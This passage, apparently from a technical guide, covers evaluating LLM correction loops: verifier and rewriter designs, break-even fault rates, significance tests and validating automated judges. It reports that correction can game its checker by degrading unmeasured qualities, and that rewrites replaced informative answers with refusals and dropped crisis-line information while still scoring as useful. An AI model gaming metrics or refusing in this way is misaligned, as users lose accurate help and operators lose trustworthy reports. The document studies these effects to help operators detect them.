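A correction loop can get an answer past its checker by making the answer worse in ways the checker doesn't measure. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested this in *RAIL Guard*, where a model scores each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including reliability (which covers factual accuracy), privacy and fairness. Of 4,276 answers from four models, 426 had an overall score below 7. The researchers tried three ways of improving them, with up to three attempts each, and had GPT-5.2 rate the results for usefulness from 1 to 5. Before correction, the failing answers had a usefulness rating of 4.70.

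| Method | Converged, all eight qualities | Converged, five fixable qualities | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer and try again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Give the original model feedback and ask it to revise | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Give the feedback to a separate, safety-tuned rewriter | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate rewriter nearly always converged, but usefulness fell by 22.3%. An operator who saw only the convergence rates would choose the rewriter. Feedback to the original model didn't reduce usefulness, but it beat simply trying again by only 7 percentage points on the five qualities that revision could fix. Of the 169 answers that still failed after this feedback, 21 had become worse.

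Verma and colleagues tested their own system using model scores and no human ratings. Most of the eight qualities have little to do with unsupported claims, so the exact rates may not apply to a factual correction step.

### Precise feedback

The feedback in a loop can apply to the whole answer or to particular words. Xiong and colleagues used RAGLens, their detector based on a model's activations, to compare the two. They took 450 answers by Llama 2 7B and had the same model revise them, giving it either the detector's verdict on the answer alone or the verdict along with the words that triggered it.

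In a sample of 45 answers, two people found faults in 32 of the originals, 28 of the versions revised with general feedback and 25 of those revised with feedback on exact words. A second version of RAGLens, built on a newer model, checked all 450 answers and counted 29 as repaired by general feedback and 36 by feedback on exact words. Three language model judges gave the same ranking, but with smaller improvements.

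All this favours exact feedback, which requires nothing extra in a system that already checks individual claims. But the difference in the human comparison was only three answers, and more than half of the sample remained faulty either way.

### Correcting while the model writes

All the loops above correct a finished draft. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead insert corrections while the model is still writing. Small classifiers read the activations of Gemma 3 12B, locate factual claims as they appear and flag the doubtful ones. In a separate prompt, the model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. The researchers trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, using rewards from classifiers that also read activations.

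The system can place the correction directly in the answer, where the model will read it before continuing, or save it for later. With corrections in the text and the best of 32 candidates for each, false claims fell by 58% compared with the original model. That figure has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the training, which made the model's unaided writing more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.
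- 35 points came from the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer.

Without insertion, the total reduction was 31%, so most of the benefit of inserting corrections came from preventing later errors. The model made slightly fewer claims (59.1 per answer instead of 63.6), but the drop is far too small to explain the result. A correction step that works on finished text can't get this benefit, although it can look for later sentences that depend on a claim it has changed.

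The individual corrections were less successful. The classifiers caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections also made the rest of the text degenerate. The method requires access to the model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro both provided the training labels and graded the results, so an independent test would be useful.

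### Rules for a correction loop

An operator should usually limit the loop to one or two rounds. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-ended answers improved mainly in the first one or two rounds, then drifted, and more right answers became wrong. The cardiology loops averaged 1.30 rounds, so a cap of two would probably affect few answers.

The system should also keep the original draft and every later version. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes an algorithm that scores how serious the remaining errors are after each round. If a rewrite makes the score clearly worse, the system goes back to the previous version. If the answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, the system stops and delivers the version with the best score so far. It also stops when the score barely changes, which saves time but doesn't mean the answer is good.

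When repeated correction fails, restoring the original advice is not always safe. If the IRS reminder clearly contradicts the draft's October payment date, the system should quote the IRS or withhold the answer rather than restore that date. Restoring the original is better when the evidence against it is weak.

Before changing a draft, the system should have evidence that doesn't come from the model that wrote it. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) describes a system that searches for passages that might refute a draft. It revises the answer only if a separate entailment model puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, it reached 80.05% accuracy, compared with 72.22% for a version of Self-RAG, in which the model critiques its own answer against retrieved passages. The system correctly answered 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong, but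 missed 60 that Self-RAG got right. Ravishankara, the sole author, used GPT-4o both to write and to grade the answers.

The evidence behind a correction needs checking too. In a programming example from *ExeCRE* (2026), a correct solution failed a test because the reference program used for the test was unreliable. Estimating the reliability of such feedback before acting on it greatly reduced needless corrections. A tax system could check whether the passage used in a refutation applies to the same taxpayers and year as the claim. That check would have prevented the system from using the military paragraph to refute the October filing date.

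When two checks disagree, the system should make the smaller change by leaving the claim alone or adding a warning instead of rewriting or deleting it. This will let some errors through, so a person should review the disagreement where a wrong claim could do serious harm. In the cardiology study, a second verifier would not have flagged 45.5% of the claims that correction made worse.

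## Designing the offline test

After choosing a verifier, an action for each kind of flag and a limit on the loop, an operator still needs to find out whether the correction step removes more errors than it adds. An offline test can largely answer this by counting the changes that made stored drafts better and those that made them worse.

### Setting up the comparison

The operator stores a set of prompts, one draft for each prompt, and the documents that the verifier may consult, then runs every version of the correction step on those drafts. If each version received fresh drafts, one could win merely because its drafts were better. *BiVerify* (2026) compared three methods for correcting mathematics answers on the same 1,190 answers, 543 right and 647 wrong. The methods fixed 61, 79 and 261 wrong answers and broke 20, 23 and 22 right ones. All three broke about 4% of the right answers, so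 the best method won only because it fixed more errors.

The test set also needs sound answers, because a test on faulty drafts alone can't measure how often the correction step spoils a good one. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports that language models correcting speech recognition transcripts without hearing the recording altered 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the error-free transcripts in three collections. One model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". The exact rates are uncertain because some collections contained few error-free transcripts and some changes affected only spelling. But the damage in those collections couldn't be detected from the overall word error rate.

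Ideally, the test set has the same share of faulty drafts as live traffic. A random sample of live answers achieves this, but if only 2% are faulty, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 to correct. The operator can add faulty drafts if it calculates the results for faulty and sound drafts separately, then weights them by their shares of live traffic. This works only if the added faults resemble the live ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) changed the mix of simple and deeply nested arithmetic problems and found that rates averaged over all the problems could predict the new results badly. Using a separate rate for each nesting depth reduced the average error.

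The test should include one version that leaves every draft untouched and another that edits every draft, without using a detector to choose which ones to edit. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows why both are useful. Zhang had 29 open models revise their own answers to benchmark questions, and also tried a gate that chose which answers to revise. For one model, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For another model on a different task, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%. Comparing that gate only with the untouched answers would have made revision look useless. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory.

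Editing every draft can also save work. If a threshold decides only whether the user receives the draft or the edited text, one run is enough to test every threshold. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) used this method to study models revising their own answers. The method wouldn't work for the Leiden system, where the threshold determined which claims went to the rewriter and so changed the edited text.

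Before looking at any results, the operator should write down what counts as a faulty answer, which comparison matters most, how much delay is acceptable and what result would stop a launch. Otherwise, if the operator compares enough versions on enough measures, something will look like an improvement by luck. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) suggest that only a version that passes such a test should go on to a small trial with live traffic. The operator should also tune prompts and thresholds on drafts that are not used in the test. The wording of prompts matters a great deal. When Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same answers, all five lowered average accuracy. The instructions that pushed harder for switching answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

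Finally, every incoming answer stays in the denominator, including any that the step withheld, that timed out or that the judge couldn't read. If withheld answers were excluded, a step could improve its score by withholding the hardest ones. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) treats unscored answers as incorrect when counting fixed and broken answers.

If an unreadable first answer counts as wrong, the test can record a correction when the revision has only made the answer readable, without changing its substance. Chen, Qu and Wang examined 12 combinations of model and task in which at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, and found that changes in readability generally affected accuracy more than changes in content did. If the rewriter completes a tax draft that breaks off halfway, that could also be miscounted as a correction, so the test should report unreadable drafts separately.

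### Counting changes in both directions

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty. The detector flags 80 of the faulty answers and 90 of the sound ones. Suppose the correction step fixes 70% of the faulty answers it edits and breaks 5% of the sound ones.

| | Sound afterwards | Faulty afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty draft | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Sound draft | 895.5 | 4.5 | 900 |
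| Total | 951.5 | 48.5 | 1,000 |

The step removes 56 errors and adds 4.5 on average, so the share of faulty answers falls from 10% to 4.85%. Of the original errors, 44 remain because the detector misses 20 and the step fails to fix 24.

The totals alone would not show this. A step that fixed 75 answers and broke 23.5 would also leave 48.5 faulty, but it would harm five times as many people whose original answer was good. Reitich illustrates the problem with a published result in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right before checking its own work and 183 afterwards. It could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of each answer before and after the check.

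The four-way table also misses some changes. If the step corrects the payment date in the tax draft but adds a false statement about state taxes, the answer is faulty both before and after, so the table doesn't show the new error. Counting claims as well as answers would reveal it. A withheld answer, which contains no fault, needs its own column. An answer also still counts as sound if the step replaces its firm October date with "you may have extra time".

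### The break-even fault rate

The benefit depends on how many drafts are faulty to begin with. Let b be the share of drafts that are faulty, r the recall, and f the share of sound drafts that the detector flags. Let q be the share of flagged faulty drafts that the step fixes, and d the share of flagged sound drafts that it breaks. The net reduction in faulty answers, as a share of all answers, is

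b × r × q − (1 − b) × f × d.

This is zero when

b = (f × d) / (r × q + f × d).

In the example, f × d is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 and r × q is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The break-even fault rate is therefore 0.005/(0.005 + 0.56), or about 0.9%. Below that rate, the step adds more errors than it removes.

| Faulty drafts in 1,000 | Fixed | Broken | Change in faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.0 | 4.5 | 51.5 fewer |
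| 20 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 fewer |
| 9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | About the same |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 more |

In Zhang's results, Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic problems and Llama 3.1 70B on reading questions each fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers when asked to revise. Revision made 19.1% of the smaller model's right answers wrong, but only 5.4% of the larger model's. Yet accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points for the smaller model and fell by 1.1 for the larger. The smaller model had started with 17% of its answers right and the larger with 89%, so the larger model had far more right answers that revision could make wrong.

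The break-even rate of 0.9% depends heavily on d. In the cardiology study, correction turned a fifth of the wrongly refuted claims into errors. If the step in the example broke the same share of the sound answers it edited, the break-even rate would be 3.4%. The rate also rises if a new error is worse than an old one left in place, perhaps because the operator is responsible for it. Counting each broken answer as three errors would raise the original 0.9% to 2.6%.

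The test may also estimate d imprecisely. If the step breaks 5 of the 90 sound drafts it edits, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 2% to 12%. Even if everything else were known exactly, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.2%. An operator whose model makes errors in 1% or 2% of answers would need many more sound drafts in the test to know whether its error rate is above or below break-even.

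### Could the result be luck?

McNemar's test is the standard check for before-and-after results of this kind. It considers only the answers that the step fixed or broke. If the step had no overall effect, each of these would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. With 100 faulty drafts, a typical result is 56 fixed and 5 broken, which would almost never happen by chance. With 20 faulty drafts, a typical result is 11 fixed and 5 broken. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 21% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the step helps.

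With so few changes, the test should use the exact coin-toss probabilities. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this when fewer than 25 answers changed and uses an approximation otherwise. The two methods can disagree in close cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models whose scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The difference was significant at the usual 5% level by the approximation (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054).

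An operator can estimate beforehand how many drafts it needs. Let s be the expected share of answers that the step fixes or breaks, and g the expected net gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, Kotawala's formula becomes

N = 7.85 × (s − g²) / g².

If 10% of drafts are faulty, s is 0.0605 and g is 0.0515, so about 170 drafts are enough. If 2% are faulty, s is 0.0161 and g is 0.0063, and the operator needs about 3,200. Testing both versions on the same drafts reduces the number of drafts needed. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a formula for separate samples typically required more than twice as many questions.

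A p-value doesn't measure how large the effect might be, so the operator should also report a confidence interval. For a paired bootstrap, a computer draws 1,000 pairs, each a draft and its corrected version, at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each pair back before drawing the next. It calculates the change in the fault rate, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For 11 answers fixed and 5 broken, this range runs from roughly 0.2 percentage points worse to 1.4 points better.

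If many drafts come from the same document or conversation, their errors tend to occur together, so the computer should draw whole documents or conversations rather than single drafts. On another leaderboard, 4 of 9 gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number rose to 6.

Testing many versions requires a stricter significance threshold. *C2-Faith* (2026) describes the simplest way to set one, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of five versions takes ten comparisons, so each p-value would have to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

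Finding no significant difference does not show that two versions are equivalent. The interval above includes both a small loss and a useful gain. To claim equivalence, the operator must choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval fits inside it. With a margin of half a percentage point, 11 fixed and 5 broken would support saying that the step isn't meaningfully worse than no correction, but not that the two are equivalent, because the true gain could be 1.4 points.

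### The Microsoft and Goodfire study

Researchers at Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used many of these methods to compare blocking with rewriting. Their study concerns harmful content, not factual error, so its rates don't show how well a system would correct a tax answer, but its design would also work well for testing factual corrections.

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) used 1,250 single-question conversations in English about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Annotators wrote the prompts, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them with external filtering switched off. People then labelled each answer for harm and relevance. A commercial Microsoft filter checked the prompts, the answers or both, and the system either blocked what the filter flagged or rewrote a flagged answer. The same filter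 checked each rewrite once, and the system blocked any that failed.

The study has two main outcomes. Usefulness is the share of all incoming prompts for which the user sees a harmless, relevant answer. Harmful exposure is the share for which the user sees a harmful answer.

| What the system does | Usefulness | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shows everything | 94.00% | 46 (3.68%) |
| Blocks flagged prompts | 47.84% | 16 (1.28%) |
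| Blocks flagged answers | 85.68% | 30 (2.40%) |
| Blocks flagged prompts and flagged answers | 45.84% | 12 (0.96%) |
| Rewrites flagged answers | 95.04% | 30 (2.40%) |

Replacing blocking with rewriting raised usefulness from 85.68% to 95.04%, a gain of 9.36 percentage points (95% interval: 7.76 to 11.04). Rewriting produced a useful result in 117 conversations where blocking did not, and there were no conversations where only blocking did.

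Blocking the 120 answers that the filter flagged stopped 16 harmful ones but also removed 104 that were harmless and relevant. Most of the gain from rewriting came from avoiding that loss. Compared with the untouched control, which showed every answer, rewriting raised usefulness by only about one percentage point, though it also cut harmful answers from 46 to 30.

The definition of "useful" is also generous, because it includes refusals that address the user's request. The system sent 83 of the 120 flagged answers for refusal and 37 for a substantive rewrite, so at least 80 of the 117 recovered answers were refusals. In one case, the original answer explained why a claim that Hindus are unintelligent was wrong. The system replaced it with a shorter refusal to promote stereotypes, and both versions received full marks for relevance.

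The same 30 harmful answers reached users with blocking and with rewriting. This was almost guaranteed, because the filter had missed all 30 and neither action affects an answer the filter doesn't flag. Rewriting could only have increased the number, by producing a harmful rewrite that passed the second check. None of the 117 rewrites shown was harmful, but that result is consistent with a true harmful rate of up to about 2.5%. Hu and colleagues therefore say their comparison is not a test of equivalence.

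The measured rate of harmful answers depends on the denominator. Users saw 30 harmful answers whether the system blocked or rewrote faulty ones, but rewriting let it show more answers overall, so harmful answers fell from 2.65% of the answers shown with blocking to 2.41% with rewriting. As a share of all 1,250 prompts, they stayed at 2.40%.

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 public prompts, with a different filter and automatic labels, to see whether the results held elsewhere. Usefulness rose from 92.55% with blocking to 95.99% with rewriting, and 35 harmful answers got through with either method. Usefulness was 95.79% when every answer was shown, so rewriting again did little more than recover the usefulness lost to blocking.

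### Delay as an outcome

Hu and colleagues also timed the rewriting. The slowest designs used GPT-5 to rewrite and took more than 17 seconds on average. Using a small model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite and a larger one to classify each request took an average of 13.8 seconds. Replacing the larger model with small classifiers that read Qwen's activations cut this to 0.47 seconds, with similar results for usefulness and harm.

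These figures understate the delay a user would notice because they leave out the time needed to write the original answer and to run the filter before and after the rewrite. Filter calls averaged between 1.07 and 2.22 seconds each, so two of them would take much longer than the half-second rewrite. Every user waits for the first filter call, even if the answer passes.

Average delays can also be misleading. The half-second rewrite adds an average of only 0.045 seconds per conversation because more than nine in ten conversations need no rewrite, but users whose answers are rewritten wait the full half second. A test should therefore time the whole path on the operator's own servers under realistic load. It should report delays for flagged and unflagged answers separately and include the slowest few percent, since a few very slow rewrites can matter more to users than the average.

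### What the two outcomes missed

Reviewers read 109 of the changed answers closely. The 37 substantive rewrites averaged 248 words, down from 382, and the 72 refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326. Some answers related to self-harm no longer included a crisis line or similar information that had been in the original. The researchers didn't record how many.

Those answers still counted as harmless and relevant, so the loss affected neither main outcome. An operator can prevent this by listing, before the test, the content that must remain after correction, such as a crisis number, a drug interaction warning or a tax deadline. The test then counts how often correction removes each item from the draft.

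### Replaying real traffic

Annotators had written about half of the 1,250 prompts to be harmful, a much higher share than in normal use. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a separate replay of 150,454 real inputs collected over two days. The replay compared two filter placements and did not test rewriting. Filtering only answers, instead of both prompts and answers, lowered the share of blocked conversations from 0.1489% to 0.1143%, a decrease of about 52 conversations. The share of shown answers that were harmful rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, an increase of about two answers.

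On the hand-written prompts, the same change had cut blocking from 52.08% to 9.60%. It also reduced blocking in real traffic, but the effect was more than a thousand times smaller. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the replayed conversations, so the harm labels came from an automatic grader that nobody had checked against human judgement on this traffic. The replay had no relevance labels, so it couldn't measure usefulness.

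Replay has a more basic limit in longer conversations. Suppose the stored draft told the taxpayer that she could pay in October, and her next message in the log was "Great, I'll move the money in September." In the replay, the correction step changes the answer to say that tax is due on April 15. Her logged reply no longer makes sense, because she was responding to the original advice. If the replay continues anyway, the model answers a message she wouldn't have sent, and none of the later results show how the conversation would have gone after the correction.

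One solution is to correct a single answer in each replay and end the replay there. This tests that correction fairly, but the conversation before it contains only uncorrected drafts. In a live service, the conversation would include the model's earlier corrected answers, and the model might build on them. That effect can be large. When Prasad and colleagues inserted corrections while the model was still writing, most of the reduction in errors came from what the model wrote afterward.

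### Randomising corrections in simulated conversations

A simulated user can reply to whatever answer the system gives, so the conversation can continue after a correction. In one experiment in *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a customer-service model handled orders for a shop while another model played the customer. Each time the service model proposed an action, such as cancelling an order, a virtual coin toss decided whether the action went ahead or a stronger model reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The conversation then continued to its end, and the researchers recorded whether the service model had completed the task.

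Because chance alone decides which cancellations get a review, the reviewed and unreviewed ones are alike on average. A difference in final success therefore measures the effect of the review, including its effects later in the conversation. A single conversation contains several of these random choices, so it provides information about several kinds of action.

With GPT-5 nano as the service model, reviewing cancellations and item changes improved final success, while the result for payment changes was inconclusive. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing requests for information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped. An operator who looked only at the average might have dropped a useful check.

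The same conversations can also be used to predict the effect of untried rules, such as reviewing every cancellation and nothing else. Sawarni and colleagues predicted the gain from nine such rules using 2,280 randomised conversations, then tested each rule directly in 456 more. Both methods showed gains for all nine rules, and for eight of them the measured gain fell within the predicted interval. These predictions rely on a statistical model of how effects vary with the history of the conversation, while the basic comparison of reviewed and unreviewed actions relies only on the random choice of which actions to review.

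A test of a correction step could work the same way. Each time the verifier flags an answer, the researchers would randomly send the simulated taxpayer either the draft or the corrected version, and at the end they would check whether she had the right payment date. This could show whether an early correction prevents later errors, or whether correcting the third answer still helps after the first two were left uncorrected. Because a model playing a taxpayer may react to a correction quite differently from a person, the test would not show what real taxpayers do.

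Sawarni and colleagues tested actions with clear results, mostly with small models, and did not study the wording of advice. They suggest using unwarranted confidence as a trigger for intervention in future work. The software can recognise a proposed cancellation automatically, but a detector has to find overconfident sentences, and the experiment can only measure the effect of correcting the ones it catches.

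## Checking the judges that score the test

An offline test needs a label of "sound" or "faulty" for every draft and every corrected answer. People can label only a few hundred of these, so most labels come from an automated judge. If the judge makes more mistakes on the drafts than on the corrected answers, or the reverse, the test can show an improvement that didn't happen.

There are several reasons to expect this. A judge from the verifier's model family will tend to accept whatever the verifier accepted. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists length and style among the factors that may influence verdicts, and correction often changes both. Corrected text can also contain features a judge has rarely seen, such as a source sentence pasted into the middle of a paragraph.

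Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows how misleading an overall accuracy figure can be. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer looked for invented facts. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the sound answers, depending on the prompt the models had received. (The samples were small, so chance could explain part of that range.)

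Crayton then compared two follow-up prompts on the same 300 cases. According to the scorer, the prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more invention than the one neutrally asking it to reconsider. When a separate model graded the answers using a written rubric, the difference was 2.3 points, which could have been chance. No person labelled the answers, so the second model's grades may also be wrong.

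### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

In the Leiden study, human annotators had marked 740 of the 916 flagged answers as faulty and 176 as clean. The published percentages imply these verdicts from the main judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, on the untouched answers:

| | Judge: faulty | Judge: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: faulty | 726 | 14 | 740 |
| Annotators: clean | 131 | 45 | 176 |
| Total | 857 | 59 | 916 |

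Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, here 726 of 740 (98.1%). Specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes, here 45 of 176 (25.6%). The judge's sensitivity is high because it flags nearly every answer, including most of the clean ones.

It agreed with the annotators on 771 answers, or 84.2%. That sounds good until one notices that a judge that flagged everything without reading it would have scored 80.8%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by removing the agreement that chance would produce:

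kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the product of the two shares of "faulty" labels (0.936 × 0.808) plus the product of the two shares of "clean" labels (0.064 × 0.192). This comes to about 0.77, which gives a kappa of about 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below the range of 0.41 to 0.60 that Masimov and colleagues count as moderate.

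### Three judges and one ranking

The three Leiden judges ranked the repairs in the same order but agreed on little else.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity on untouched answers | 25.6% | 21.6% | 2.3% |
| Kappa with the annotators | 0.317 | 0.203 | 0.029 |
| Drop in judged faults after deletion | 39.2 points | 26.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Drop in judged faults after rewriting | 28.4 points | 20.9 points | 1.5 points |

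Mulakkayala and colleagues say that the judges' effect estimates differed by up to about ninefold. That matches the results for deletion, but the estimates for rewriting differed by more than eighteenfold. Agreement between pairs of judges (kappa) ranged from 0.072 to 0.481.

Gemma flagged almost every answer in every version, so its results could show little improvement. Llama is a fairer comparison with Qwen, because the two had similar specificity and flagged a similar share of the untouched answers. Deletion reduced the share of answers flagged by 26 points with Llama as the judge and by 39 with Qwen. Qwen's figure may be inflated because Qwen was also the verifier, so deletion removed exactly the claims it had rejected. The study can't confirm this, because the two models also differ in other ways.

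The shared ranking is better evidence than any one of these percentages, but it doesn't count as three independent confirmations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often ten judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two judges' errors. By the usual formula, n judges with correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. The ten judges were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and three with the same correlation would be equivalent to about two. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

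*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found even closer overlap on hard cases. Three language model judges evaluated 84 cases that a different type of model had gotten wrong with high confidence. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

The Leiden judges may also all be sensitive to answer length. Deletion left the shortest answers and rewriting left the longest, so a judge that wrongly flagged sentences at random would tend to produce the same ranking.

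### Correcting a judged rate

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can recover the real fault rate:

corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For example, if 10% of a set of answers are faulty, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 18% of the set, 9% correctly and 9% by mistake. The formula turns the 18% back into 10%. With a good judge, the adjustment is usually modest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% when deciding whether items from two peer reviews were similar. At those rates, the formula adjusts a judged rate of 10% to 8.1%.

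The Qwen judge flagged 65.2% of the rewritten answers. The formula gives

(0.652 + 0.256 − 1) / (0.981 + 0.256 − 1) = −0.39,

or a fault rate of minus 39%. For replacement the result is minus 53%, and for deletion minus 85%.

A set of answers can't have a negative number of faults, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. The judge had flagged 74.4% of the untouched answers that annotators considered clean. If it treated edited text the same way, it would flag about 74.4% of the rewritten answers even if rewriting had removed every fault, but it flagged fewer. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because raising the corrected rate to zero would require a specificity of 35%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 33%.

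One possibility is that editing changed the judge's error rates. The rewritten answers are shorter, and most of their claims had passed a verifier that was the same model as the judge. Using the same model for both roles can't be the full explanation, though, because Llama took no part in the verification and its corrected rate after rewriting is minus 49%.

Alternatively, the human labels may be incomplete. When Yu and colleagues rechecked RAGTruth, they found faults in more than a third of the test answers originally marked as clean. If the same share of these 176 answers, about 68, were really faulty and Qwen had flagged them all, its specificity would be 45/108, or 42%, and the corrected rate after rewriting would be plus 17%. Both explanations may be partly right. The stored data isn't enough to separate them, so people would have to label a sample of the rewritten answers.

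The formula also fails when a judge barely distinguishes faulty answers from clean ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For Gemma the denominator is about 0.019, so a change of one percentage point in the judged rate would move the corrected rate by more than 50 points.

A judge that misses every defect is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a live transaction-handling system where the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judged defect rate is zero, the formula can only return zero or less.

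### Finding what the verifier missed

A test that covers only flagged claims can measure false alarms but not missed errors. Finding missed errors requires checking claims that the verifier accepted, which Masimov and colleagues did in two stages.

They first had a second verifier, GPT-5.4, recheck all 606 refuted claims and a sample of 300 accepted ones against the same passages. The two verifiers agreed 74.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.505. The second verifier confirmed 234 of the 284 genuine errors. But it also refuted 113 of the 235 correct claims that the first had refuted by mistake, so the recheck removed only about half of the false alarms. GPT-5.4 had also written the drafts, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

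The study's clinical expert then reviewed 100 of the 300 accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict. The sample consisted of all 11 claims that the second verifier disputed and 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

| Accepted claims | In the sample of 300 | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second verifier agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |
| The second verifier disputed the claim | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |

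The expert found five errors in 100 claims, but 5% would be too high an estimate because the review included every disputed claim and fewer than a third of the rest. Each group has to count according to its share of the 300:

(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 2.2% + 1.0% = 3.2%.

The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, which is wide because the estimate rests on five errors and one expert.

All five were small deviations. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another upgraded a recommendation from Class IIa to Class I. Masimov and colleagues think a checker that directly compared numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five.

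The pipeline accepted 14,274 claims, so an error rate of 3.2% means about 452 of them were wrong (95 to 963). The loop doesn't correct claims the verifier accepted, so most of these errors probably reached the final answers. The study's headline result, that only 32 of 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, leaves them out and so probably understates how many answers were wrong.

The share of answers affected depends on how the 452 errors were spread. It would be 24% if each error were in a different answer, and about 21% if errors fell independently among the roughly seven accepted claims in each answer. Even if every accepted claim in an affected answer were wrong, the share would be about 3%, nearly twice the headline figure.

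The verifier caught 284 errors on first reading and, by the same estimate, missed about 452. Its recall was therefore roughly 39%, though the interval runs from 23% to 75%.

Claims that the second verifier disputed were twelve times as likely to be wrong as claims it accepted, so they are good candidates for human review. Reviewers also need to check some claims that both models accepted, because about two thirds of the estimated missed errors were in that group.

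### Spending a small budget of human labels

People should first label a random sample of drafts and their corrected versions. The same people should label both versions of each answer, in mixed order and without knowing which is which. Crayton recommends this matched comparison because, unlike a general accuracy score for the judge, it tests the difference that the study will report.

An operator may also want to label the hardest cases to find failures, but those labels need to stay separate from the rest. In Crayton's study, the scorer's F1 was 0.669 on a sample chosen for difficulty and 0.916 on the balanced sample.

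The operator can then combine its human labels with many more judge labels in two ways. One is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and apply the formula above. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten sound and ten faulty answers, then collecting more of whichever type adds most to the uncertainty. When faults are rare, this usually means labelling more sound answers, because a small error in the specificity then has a large effect.

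The other is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the judge's rate and uses the human labels to measure how far off the judge is:

estimate = λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled answers) + (human rate − λ × judge's rate on the labelled answers),

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose that people label 200 corrected answers chosen at random and find 11% faulty, while the judge flags 20% of the same 200 and 18% of another 5,000. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 9% + (11% − 10%) = 10%. The judge's verdicts suggest that the 200 contained slightly more faults than usual, so the estimate is a little lower than the human figure.

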